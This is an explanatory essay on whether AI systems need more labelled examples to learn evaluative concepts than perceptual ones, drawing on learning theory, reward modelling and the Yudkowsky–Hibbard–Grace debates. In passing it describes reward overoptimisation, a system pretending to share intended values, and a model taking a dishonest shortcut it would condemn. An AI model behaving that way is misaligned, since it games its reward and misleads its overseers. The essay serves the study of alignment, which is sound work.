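# How many examples it takes to learn evaluative concepts compared with perceptual categories

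## What is being compared, and what counts as needing more examples

Machine learning systems get many of their abilities from labelled examples, which are items that people have sorted or ranked. To build software that recognises dogs, a developer collects photographs and pays people to mark each one "dog" or "not dog". To improve a chatbot's answers, a developer has it write two answers to the same question and pays people to pick the better one. In both cases, a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs match most of the labels, and the developer hopes it will do as well on photographs and answers that nobody has labelled.

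Learning to recognise what a thing is and learning to judge how good it is are mechanically much alike. Whether judging takes far more labelled examples matters in practice because labels cost money. It also matters for AI safety, where there is a worry that distinctions based on people's values are unusually hard to teach by example. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes a similar comparison, asking how many labelled pictures of cats a learner needs before it can classify new pictures within some margin of error, and how many labelled examples of courage it needs before it can classify new acts as courageous.

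### Recognising and judging

A perceptual category is a class that people assign by what something looks or sounds like. *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli* describes such a category as a region in a psychological space. Each sight or sound is a point in that space, and its label depends on which side of a boundary it falls on. With conceptual categories, a logical rule can override appearance. For example, an animal born of cat parents is a cat, whatever it looks like. "Dog" can be either kind of category. A breeder may identify dogs by descent, but a person labelling a photograph can judge only by the animal's appearance, so in that case "dog" is a perceptual category.

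Perceptual categories can be hard to learn. Identifying who painted a picture and telling a cancerous skin lesion from a benign one are both perceptual tasks in *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*, and people improve greatly at them with practice. Comparing "dog" with the most contested moral question available would mostly measure a difference in difficulty, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to values.

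An evaluative concept classifies or ranks things by how good, bad, acceptable or beautiful they are. Philosophers divide these concepts into thin and thick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives "good" and "wrong" as examples of thin concepts, which evaluate while describing very little, and "courageous" as an example of a thick one. Calling Jane courageous both praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. Purely descriptive words such as "cat" and "red" are neither thin nor thick. Thick concepts are not limited to morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes "shrewd", "gullible" and "banal" among them. "Better answer" is about as thin as a label gets, because the person labelling has to decide whether accuracy, tone or length makes an answer better.

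Many labels are mixed. "Aggressive dog", "toxic comment" and "healthy meal" each combine something an observer can largely see in the item with a judgment about it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on such cases. It used 2,000 items in each of four settings (photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and short online comments), with a simple invented rule for each setting, such as a school meal policy or a pet code for an apartment building. For every item, twenty people said whether the factual features named in the rule, such as high sugar content, were present. Twenty others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Both groups judged the same items, so whether a label is perceptual or evaluative depends on the question asked, and one item can have a label of each kind.

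### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated probability. The definition needs the probability because the training examples are a random draw, and an unlucky draw can mislead any learner. The error in question is error on fresh items. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, keeps this "population error" apart from the error on the training sample and proves a simple bound linking them. If the learner chooses from a finite list of H candidate rules, then

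N ≥ (ln(2H) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

examples are enough to bring the two errors within ε of each other, for every rule on the list at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidate rules, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that comes to about 3,500 examples.

The formula does not depend on what the labels are about, so learning to recognize dogs and learning to recognize good answers would each take 3,500 examples if the lists of rules were the same length. The bound also does not guarantee that any rule on the list is accurate. If the best of the million rules is wrong on a fifth of new items, a learner can discover this from the examples but cannot use them to find a better rule on the list.

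A learning curve turns the question round and gives the error for each number of examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as the expected error on new data, averaged over all the training sets of size n that the learner might have drawn. Researchers often fit it with a power law that levels off:

error(n) = floor + A·n^(−α)

The floor is the error that remains however many examples the developer adds. A sets the initial error above the floor, and the exponent α determines how fast that excess shrinks as examples are added. Halving the excess takes four times the data at α = 0.5 and 1,024 times the data at α = 0.1.

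It is tempting to read the floor as a fact about the labels alone, and bad labels do contribute. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides the curve into a stretch where the learner has too little data to do much, a stretch of steady power-law improvement, and a final flat stretch, for which it gives mislabelled samples as a likely cause. Its own experiments on real applications had not yet reached that flat stretch, though toy problems had. But the model matters too. Viering and Loog report a case with an exact solution. Items sit at positions between 0 and 1, and an item at position x belongs to the first of two classes with probability x. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training example ends up wrong one time in three, however much data it has. The best possible rule, which guesses the likelier class at each position, is wrong only one time in four.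 (The copying learner gets to its floor very fast, incidentally: ten examples bring it within about one percentage point.)

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) found something similar in large image models. It fitted curves of error on a final task against the model's performance on an earlier, general training task, rather than against n. The fitted floor for the same final task changed when the earlier task or the number of labelled examples changed, which would not happen if the floor were an error intrinsic to the final task. Any floor is therefore specific to a particular model and set of labels.

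### Two curves that look the same

A high floor and a low exponent are very different problems, but they can be nearly impossible to tell apart over a short range of n. For example, one hypothetical learner might have a floor of 20% and approach it quickly (error = 0.20 + 3.16·n^(−0.5)), while another has no floor and improves slowly (error = 0.687·n^(−0.12)).

| Training examples | Floor of 20%, fast approach | No floor, slow approach |
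|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2,000 | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 | 25.0% | 25.4% |
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 23.4% |
| 100,000 | 21.0% | 17.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3% | 13.1% |

Between 1,000 and 8,000 examples, the curves are never much more than half a point apart. A test set of 1,000 items gives an error estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an experimenter who stopped at 8,000 examples could not reliably tell the two learners apart. But the slow learner can reach 15% error with roughly 320,000 examples, a large but feasible number, while the other learner will never reach it.

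Real curves have the same weakness. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) took an image classifier's errors at four training-set sizes, redrew each one a hundred times from its estimated spread, and refitted the curve each time. The error at a given size and the local sensitivity to more data were stable, but the estimated floor varied widely. They advise against comparing fitted floors and exponents between curves one parameter at a time, and report the two stable quantities instead.

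Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula, including the power law, fits all learning curves, and that performance sometimes even gets worse with more data. In one study of 121 datasets that they review, an exponential curve with a floor fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. The power law is still the most common choice for neural networks and a reasonable summary over the measured range, but using it to estimate a floor far beyond that range is risky.

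### How a machine learns from "this one is better"

Each label in a set of dog photographs describes one photograph, whereas evaluative labels for chatbots usually record which of two items is better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback. These comparisons train a reward model, also called a preference model, which takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a single numerical score.

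Training goes as follows. A chatbot writes two answers to a question, and a person picks one. The reward model scores both, giving r1 and r2. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then converts the scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(answer 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r1 − r2)))

Training minimizes a loss, −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose two answers have scores of 2 and 1. The predicted probability that the person chooses the first is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if they did choose it and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the latter case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices.

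*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores affect the probability that people prefer one answer to another, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, and by how much, but not that either is good. The Bradley-Terry model also treats human choices as noisy. If two answers' true scores differ by one point, it predicts that people will pick the worse one 27% of the time. Even a reward model with perfect scores would then disagree with that share of the labels on such pairs, however many examples it was trained on.

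The amount of data that developers use is a poor guide to how much the task requires. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, but 3,000 might have done nearly as well. Finding out would require measuring performance at several dataset sizes.

### What the learner already knows

Nearly all of these systems have already trained on a large body of general text or images before training on the labels in question. They may therefore have learned a good deal about dogs, or about what people praise and complain about, without labelled examples of either.

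Developers then adapt the pretrained model. Fine-tuning continues training on the new labels and adjusts the model's internal weights, usually all of them. A linear probe leaves the weights frozen and trains only a simple linear classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. If a probe does well with few labels, the activations already contained the distinction in a form a linear classifier could detect. Reward models also start from pretrained models. The standard design adds a small linear layer that turns a language model's final internal state into a score.

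In a learning curve for a pretrained model, n counts only the labels for the task at hand. If a classifier learns "dog" from a hundred labels after pretraining on millions of images, n is a hundred, even though the classifier also relies on what it learned from those millions. Similarly, n for a reward model excludes the large part of the internet's arguments that the model processed in pretraining. But n still measures how many labels a developer has to pay for on top of pretraining.

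### Three meanings of "needs more examples"

If judging answers does turn out to need more labels than spotting dogs, the result could reflect any of three situations, which call for different remedies.

The floor may be higher, perhaps because people disagree about which answer is better or change their minds, or because the model cannot represent what they are responding to. Several measurements are relevant here. Inter-rater agreement is how often two people give the same label to the same item, either raw or corrected for chance. Label noise is the share of labels that differ from the ones the learner should learn. The rater ceiling is the accuracy a typical human rater reaches when predicting the other raters' majority label. Where the floor is the problem, "needs more examples" is misleading, because no number of examples from the same source will help. Clearer instructions, several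 raters per item, or a better model might help.

Error may approach its floor more slowly. In that case, collecting more labels helps, at a rate described by the exponent.

Average accuracy may also be high while unusual and extreme cases stay undetermined. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) offers a simple model of how this happens. A learner meets situations at random, each with its own frequency, and in the simplest version masters a situation the first time it comes up. With a hundred equally common situations, a thousand examples leave almost nothing unseen. But a situation that comes up once in 10,000 draws still has a 37% chance of never having appeared after 10,000 examples. It adds less than 0.004 percentage points to the average error, so a test set drawn from the same source would almost certainly miss it. The model assumes that nothing learned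 from one situation carries over to another, so real networks, which do generalise, should do better than these figures. Researchers disagree about how much better, particularly on evaluative questions.

Rare cases can also make the approach slow. In Novikov's model, the curve is exponential when situations are equally common and follows a power law when there is a long tail of rare ones. Novikov also shows that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so the cause of a slow curve can't be inferred from its shape alone. Undetermined cases are different because they may do no visible harm until the mix of situations changes. Optimisation is one cause of such a change. A chatbot trained to score highly on a reward model will drift towards whatever answers score highest, including odd ones that no rater compared. When this goes so far that true quality stalls or falls while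 the score keeps rising, researchers call it overoptimisation.

In the following sections, studies of disagreement between raters mainly provide evidence about the floor. Measured learning curves depend on both the floor and the speed of approach, so they have the ambiguity that the two invented learners illustrate. Tests on unfamiliar material, and tests in which a system optimises against a learned score, provide evidence about the cases that the labels left undetermined.

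## Arguments that values are, or are not, unusually hard to learn from examples

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed a way of building intelligent machines that love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more capable machines as their basic emotions, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. On this plan, a machine could learn a value in the same way it learns to recognise dogs.

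Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the machine Hibbard proposed might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea. No person would be fooled by a tiny smiley face, he argued, and a superintelligent machine would read expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he also complained that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's goals from its means, with a particular kind of neural network.

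### Boundaries drawn by what people care about

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), answers that the hard part is learning whether the difference between a molecular smiley face and a smiling person matters, since any competent machine will detect the difference. He imagines a training set of eleven pictures, with three smiles marked positive and eight frowns, cats, boats and cars marked negative. The rules "a smiling human face" and "a smile shape of any size" both fit all eleven labels. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

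Yudkowsky supports his argument by counting the ways to classify images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into positive and negative. A learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image. The count is correct, but it is the same for "dog" as for "good", and image classifiers learn "dog" well, evidently because their biases suit that category. To show that values are unusually hard to learn, Yudkowsky needs to explain why biases that work for dogs would fail for values.

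In Yudkowsky's story about tanks, researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon finds that the network does no better than chance, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days. Yudkowsky admits that the story may be invented. Even if it is true, it does not show that values are unusually hard to learn, because "tank" is a perceptual category and any learner can fail when conditions change.

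*Unnatural Categories*, a companion essay, explains why, using the example of poison. Whether a substance is a fatal poison depends partly on what people value, even though it seems like a fact one could test by giving the substance to somebody and seeing whether they die. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of a brain but leaves the body able to breathe in a hospital bed. People call the first dangerous and the second fatal because they care more about brains than about kidneys. Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it.

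New cases can raise considerations that played no part in the old ones. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. Labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help decide whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was breathing with a mostly destroyed brain, so the considerations that decide her case did not affect any of the labels.

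Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, makes the same argument about the word "person". Suppose programmers teach a system that rocks, shoes and cats are not people and that Alice, Bob and Carol are, but forget about brains frozen in the hope of later revival. By most simple measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the simplest rule that fits the examples will probably class it with the rocks. Another example in the entry is a cancer drug with side effects. A 5% rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone probably doesn't matter, but a 5% rise in serotonin that alters the patient's mood matters a good deal. A system could know all the relevant chemistry without knowing this difference.

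Yudkowsky points out that, by this argument, even "paperclip" can become an unnatural category when a machine's goal is to make paperclips for their own sake. For people the category is fairly natural, because anyone in doubt can check whether the thing holds paper together. After being shown paperclips, staples and glue sticks, the machine might sort them as its designers would, but then consider making paperclips the size of molecules, which the designers never thought of. No experiment on these objects can settle whether they are real paperclips, because the answer depends on what the designers would have wanted.

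The difficulty comes from using a category as a goal, even when the category is not evaluative. A reader's comment beneath *Unnatural Categories* suggests why. In ordinary conversation, two people's concepts can differ at the edges without causing trouble, as long as both pick out the same existing things. But a concept used as a goal has to be passed on with its edges intact. If that is right, "dog" would cause just as much trouble in a machine built to produce as many dogs as possible. An experiment that finds a learned value breaking down under optimization therefore needs to optimize equally hard for a perceptual category as a comparison.

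### How much information a value contains

A second argument concerns how much information values contain. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* holds that an AI that must act well without any further information from people would need preferences containing a large amount of data. The bound that Zhao proves gives a rough idea of how many labeled examples that could require. Picking out one of the million candidate rules that called for about 3,500 examples takes about 20 bits. If the rule took 10,000 bits, the same formula would give about 1.4 million examples.

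That figure is a guarantee for a learner with no preference among the rules, and a learner with a suitable bias could need far fewer examples. A rule's length also depends on the language it is written in. "Whatever most people would call cruel" is a short rule for a learner that can already predict those judgments. Arbital argues that value-laden categories stay complicated even for a system with an excellent model of the facts. But what people approve of is itself a fact about the world, and people have written about it extensively. A model trained on that writing might already hold most of the 10,000 bits.

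Yudkowsky considers a version of this shortcut in which the machine asks a person whether something is a paperclip and sees whether they say yes. He replies that "ask", "me" and "say yes" have edge cases of their own. In 2004, Hibbard amended his proposal so that human expressions of agreement would help to define happiness, and Yudkowsky responded that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers in agreement. This objection is again about extreme cases, so a machine might still be able to predict real people's answers to ordinary questions from very few labels.

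### Shapelessness

Some moral philosophers hold a related view, that evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things a concept such as "cruel" applies to have nothing in common that one could state without using evaluative terms. The idea goes back to John McDowell, and Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects several illustrations of it. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease somebody who is easily hurt or leave a friend off the guest list for a party, but the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. Refusing a child chocolate may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may still be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Väyrynen quotes Debbie Roberts, who concludes that an outsider could not learn to mimic how people use an evaluative word without engaging with their evaluations.

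If evaluative concepts are shapeless, a machine that received only neutral descriptions of acts would still have a high error rate on new cases, however many labelled examples it received. It could memorise those examples, but nothing in the descriptions would let it classify other acts reliably.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argue that there must be a pattern in how moral words apply, because people learn them from a limited number of cases and then apply them to new ones. They use a broken promise to show how moral judgement follows descriptive information. We first think the act wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

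Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way too. This guarantees an exact link between descriptions and verdicts, but the link might be only an endless list of unrelated cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that even philosophers who use this principle to defend moral rules concede that they need further premises about meaning or knowledge. One such premise is that people learn moral words, since a child could not learn a list of cases with no common pattern. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* offers a limited defence of shapelessness, the thesis that the cases a moral word covers share no descriptive pattern, against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, without trying to prove that the thesis is true.

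Even if humans can learn evaluative concepts from examples, that doesn't show how many examples a learner without their very helpful starting point would need. A child learning "cruel" already knows what it is like to be hurt or left out, and so do the adults who correct her. Arbital similarly argues that people underestimate the complexity of their values because that complexity is built into them.

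Väyrynen's own objection is more useful for comparing values with perceptual categories such as dogs. He argues that many non-evaluative words behave the same way. Nobody has defined "horse" or "red" without relying on the concept itself. The same is true of "painful" and of some biological terms for bodily structures, which can keep their role in development while the genes or cells beneath them change. Yet image classifiers learn "horse" from photographs, so if "cruel" resists definition in the way "horse" does, that is no reason to expect it to need more labels.

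A language model is not much like Roberts's outsider, who is restricted to neutral descriptions. Its training text is full of insiders calling things cruel, arguing over whether they were, and apologising. If the model applies "cruel" well, that doesn't refute the claim that the outsider would fail, but it makes the claim less relevant to how developers build these systems.

### The analogy with faces

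Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in learned values would be disastrous. She is answering the argument that human value is "fragile", meaning that leaving out one component, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a future that repeats a single perfect moment for ever. She replies that human faces could equally be called fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet machine learning systems trained to produce faces almost never leave out the nose. Almost none of the artificial portraits she had seen on a website that generates them were blatantly abnormal. Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose, but a system that learns from a great deal of data makes smaller errors, spread more evenly.

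Grace uses d for the distance between the values people want a system to have and the values it ends up with. She accepts that a finite number of examples will leave some error, and that d could be very large if training produced a system that only pretended to share the intended values. Otherwise she expects d to be small, and to shrink with more data. People also differ in their values, perhaps partly because they too learn them from examples, and she thinks machines could probably learn more accurately than people do.

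She is surely right that deleting a component is a poor model of how trained systems go wrong. But in the molecular smiley face example, the learned rule agrees with the intended one on every face anyone has photographed and differs from it elsewhere, without any component being deleted. Whether the difference between them, d, is small depends on where one measures it.

One reply to Grace builds on this. The website shows typical outputs of a system that imitates photographs, whereas a machine that pursued faces as a goal would look for the most facelike image possible. The image that scores highest on a learned measure of "face" may not look like a face, so the quality of the typical portraits is little evidence of what would happen if a system searched for the best possible outcome according to learned values. The reply is sound, but its example is a perceptual category. It supports the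 view that learned measures are unreliable at their extremes, but gives no reason to think that values are worse than faces in this respect.

Another reply is that people label values less reliably than perceptual categories. They are nearly perfect judges of whether a picture shows a normal face, and they can reject the green goo at a glance. They are much worse at judging whether a policy, a piece of advice or a long report is good, especially when the consequences are slow to appear. Their labels will then contain mistakes, and they may not notice when the trained system repeats them. If the mistakes are systematic, a learner that predicts the labels perfectly will have learned what looks good to the raters rather than what is good, and more labels from the same raters will only reinforce this.

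The analogy is also weak evidence about how many labels are needed to learn values, because a face generator learns from many photographs of real faces, which nobody needs to label as good or bad. There is no comparable collection of good futures. The nearest thing may be human writing about what is good and bad, which later debate focused on.

### Knowing what is good and acting on it

OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually followed the intention behind an instruction when the literal wording would have led to a silly result. Some people concluded that the older arguments had overstated how hard values are to learn. In their view, GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Its judgments were also available to anyone who asked, rather than hidden inside the model, so developers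 could in principle use them to measure how good an outcome is.

Defenders of the older arguments replied that the hard part was always supposed to be getting a machine to act on human values, since a sufficiently intelligent one would work out what people want.

This reply is only partly convincing as an account of the original argument. *Magical Categories* calls it a novice's mistake to think the problem is making an AI do what people want when it would prefer to do something else. Yudkowsky writes there that the real problem is "one of communication", of transmitting the boundaries of categories such as "good". A model that draws those boundaries about where people do has made progress on that problem. However, he says in the same sentence that no training data can fully delineate them, and ordinary ethical questions do not test that claim. Language models can also answer correctly when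 asked about the molecular smiley face, but this is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the example has been on the internet since 2008 and is no longer a case that nobody thought of.

A system can judge well without acting well. For example, it can give the right answer about a dishonest shortcut and still take the shortcut when working on a task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a relevant experiment on midtraining, a stage between a model's general pretraining and its later, more specialised training. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, mostly fictional, about AI systems choosing well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems choosing badly, and left a third without this stage. All three then went through the same training in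 reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. Chat tests showed no consistent difference between the two sets of documents, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on one test of concern for human well-being. Average scores on tasks the models had to carry out did not differ significantly. Training could therefore change which action a model picked in a story without changing what it did. But the tasks also resembled the training documents less than the multiple-choice questions did, which may explain the result as much as any gap between judging and acting. The researchers add that 340 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) may have been too little text to change behaviour.

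If a model judges well after a few hundred labels, any later misbehaviour is not evidence that values take more labels to learn than the category "dog". Its good judgement is also not evidence that those labels were enough to make it behave well.

### Is judging the easy part?

Some argue that judging outcomes is easier to learn than bringing them about, and should hold up better in new situations. They note that adding only a small layer turns a language model into a reward model, that checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and that small children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. They also argue that because people discuss values constantly, a model trained on human text should learn them along with everything else.

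The last of these is the most relevant here because it predicts that relatively few evaluative labels will be needed after pretraining. The others compare judging with acting, but judging could be far easier than acting and still need ten times as many labels as recognising. The small added layer shows that the final step takes little training, though much of the learning may have happened in pretraining instead. The rules for checking proofs are fixed in advance, whereas a reward model has to learn the standard it applies, and that standard is what the two sides disagree about.

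Supporters of this view also say that a cautious system can treat anything it is unsure of as bad. Arbital similarly suggests asking a system to avoid all side effects and to check any that remain with a person, because "any side effect" may be a simpler category than "any bad side effect". It compares this to a library of every possible book, which holds less information than a library of only one. Such caution would reduce the number of labels that developers need, but the system would refuse or ask about many harmless things. The approach also works only if the system recognises which cases are doubtful. A learner that had settled on "a smile shape of any size" would not flag the molecular smiley face as doubtful.

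### What each side should expect to find

The two sides disagree less about ordinary material than their conclusions suggest. In *Unnatural Categories*, the paperclip machine sorts new test items as its designers would before it goes wrong, so low error on a normal test set does not count against Yudkowsky, and Grace expects low error too. If error on evaluative labels instead stayed high however many examples the learner saw, that would support the people who doubt human judgement, and the remaining error should then track disagreement and error among raters. Strong shapelessness also predicts that error would stay high, but only when the learner has nothing except neutral descriptions to work from, and even when the raters agree.

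Comparing the exponents of learning curves, which measure how quickly error falls as labels are added, would test the claim that values are complex. If the boundary of "good" is complicated in the learner's existing representation, error above the floor should fall more slowly for evaluative labels than for perceptual ones, even after pretraining. If pretraining has already supplied most of the information, the two curves should look alike, and a few hundred labels may be enough for either. Much depends on how many separate considerations a judgement draws on, and learning theory can convert that number into an estimate of the labels needed.

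The sharpest disagreement concerns cases far from the training data. Yudkowsky's argument implies that a system searching for high scores will find cases where the learned value differs from the intended one, and that more labels from the ordinary range will not eliminate them. Grace expects few terrible value systems to lie close to good ones, and expects more data to bring the learned values closer still. To test whether values are special, an experimenter would have to optimise equally hard for high scores on a learned "good answer" and a learned "dog". If both failed in the same way, the cause would be optimising against learned categories in general, as the paperclip example suggests. If only "good answer" failed, the explanation would have to involve values or the people who labelled the examples.

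## What learning theory predicts about noise, dimension and comparisons

In learning theory, the number of examples needed to learn an evaluative concept or a perceptual category depends on the same quantities, such as how many rules the learner is choosing among, how noisy the labels are and how accurate the result has to be. If evaluative concepts need more examples, then according to the theory a difference in one of these quantities must account for the gap. Some of these differences can produce only a small gap, while others can produce a very large one.

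### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, describe a customs official who is learning to spot smugglers from visible traits such as nervousness. During training the official searches everybody, so every traveller comes with a correct label. Suppose that one of N possible rules is perfect and that the official adopts any rule that fits every case so far. Then

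m = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ)

searches are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts with a rule whose error is above ε. Such a rule fits one random case with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m cases with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N such rules, so with m set by the formula, the chance that any of them fits all m cases is below δ. With a million rules, a 5% error and 95% confidence, m is 337. Zhao's formula gave about 3,500 for the same settings because it applies even when no rule on the list is perfect.

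Now suppose that the official sometimes misses a hidden package. Angluin and Laird give each label an independent probability η, below one half, of coming out reversed. Perhaps no rule fits every case any more, so the official picks the one with the fewest disagreements. A rule whose true error is d disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

η + d(1 − 2η).

The perfect rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η, and a rule with error ε disagrees with them at rate η + ε(1 − 2η). Noise therefore narrows the gap between the two rules from ε to ε(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2η)².

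Angluin and Laird's full bound for noisy labels, (2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²)) · ln(2N/δ), also has ε² where the noiseless one has ε, so it overstates how many extra examples noise requires. A later paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, gives a bound that grows as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, with the same multiplier for noise.

Researchers can't observe η directly, but they can easily count how often two raters agree. If each rater independently reverses labels at rate η, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is A = (1 − η)² + η². Then 2A − 1 = 1 − 4η + 4η² = (1 − 2η)², and the multiplier is 1/(2A − 1).

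| Agreement between two raters | Flip rate of each rater | Multiplier on examples |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| 73% | 16% | 2.2 |
| 63% | 24.5% | 3.8 |
| 55% | 34% | 10 |
| 50.5% | 45% | 100 |

People comparing chatbot answers typically agree 63% or 73% of the time. On this model, that much noise means that learning from their comparisons takes two to four times as many examples as learning from clean labels. The factor would reach a hundred only if raters were almost guessing.

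The true error keeps falling towards zero as labels accumulate, even when some labels are randomly flipped. But if the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, the measured error levels off above zero. With η = 0.16, a learner whose true error is 5% disagrees with 19.4% of the test labels. An experimenter could easily conclude that the learner had not learned the concept, even though most of the disagreements were due to raters' slips.

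A developer can also get cleaner labels by paying three people to label each item and taking the majority. At η = 0.16, this cuts the label error rate to 6.9% and the multiplier from 2.2 to 1.3. But each item needs three labels, so the total number of labels rises from 2.2 to 4.0 times the number needed without noise. If the noise is random, labeling new items is a better use of the money.

### Disagreement that is not a coin flip

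Real raters reverse labels more often on some pairs of answers than on others. Suppose half of all pairs are so unequal that everybody agrees about them, and the other half are ties on which raters guess. Overall agreement is then 75% and the formula gives a multiplier of 2, even though the unequal pairs need no extra labels and there is nothing to learn from the ties.

Raters can also disagree without anyone making an error. If 60% of raters consistently prefer short answers and 40% consistently prefer thorough ones, two random raters will agree 52% of the time on a pair that sets brevity against thoroughness. This gives a multiplier of 25, so to work out which side is in the majority, a learner that sees only the pooled labels may well need 25 times as many as it would if the labels were noise-free. If it also knew which group each rater belonged to, it could predict every label exactly.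 The multiplier therefore comes from pooling people with different values, and the formula doesn't determine whether the majority's preference is the "correct" label.

Mistakes that all the raters share do not show up as disagreement. If a confident tone misleads every rater on the same tenth of pairs, the raters agree perfectly and the multiplier is 1. Angluin and Laird contrast their random flips with "malicious" errors, which an adversary chooses to do the most damage. They cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can guarantee an error of ε if the share of malicious errors is ε or more. By contrast, a learner can overcome random flips at any rate below one half. Raters' shared biases presumably fall between the two, since nobody designs them to mislead but they do not cancel out.

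### Close calls and the speed of learning

Noise concentrated on close calls can change the exponent of the learning curve as well as multiply the number of labels needed. Let p(x) be the probability that a rater gives item x a positive label. The best possible rule guesses the more likely label for each item, and |2p(x) − 1| measures how clear-cut the item is, from 0 when raters split evenly to 1 when they all agree.

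Statisticians use two standard conditions on this margin. Massart's condition requires every item to have a margin of at least some fixed h. Random flipping at a constant rate satisfies it, with h = 1 − 2η. Tsybakov's condition is looser and limits only how common close calls are, by requiring that the share of items with a margin of t or less be at most C·t^β. If the best rule is among those that the learner can represent, and the set of rules is not too rich, the error above the floor then shrinks roughly as

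n^(−(1+β)/(2+β)).

With β = 0, there is no limit on close calls and the exponent is 1/2, so cutting the excess error to a tenth takes 100 times the data. As β grows, close calls become rarer and the exponent approaches 1, at which the same improvement would take 10 times the data. With β = 1, the exponent is 2/3 and the improvement takes about 32 times the data. Viering and Loog's example, in which an item's position is also its class probability, has β = 1.

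People rarely split evenly over whether a photograph shows a dog, but when one chatbot writes both answers to a question, the two are often about equally good. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect slower learning from comparisons of answers. That reason depends on which items raters are given, though, rather than on whether they are judging values. Margins would be wide if raters compared fluent answers with gibberish, and narrow if they had to tell apart two similar breeds of dog.

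In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ran an experiment that isolates the effect of margins. They invented 16 items, used a small neural network to score how well each went with each of the others, and generated noisy comparisons from the scores. They then respaced the scores evenly, without changing their order, and generated a second set of comparisons. A network that learned from the evenly spaced scores ranked the items much more accurately when comparisons were scarce, and its advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. The number of comparisons needed to learn the same ranking can therefore depend on how far apart the scores are.

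Mistakes on close calls may not matter much in practice, because the two answers are nearly equal in quality. A reward model could therefore need many labels to reach 90% accuracy but fairly few to choose answers that are almost as good as the best.

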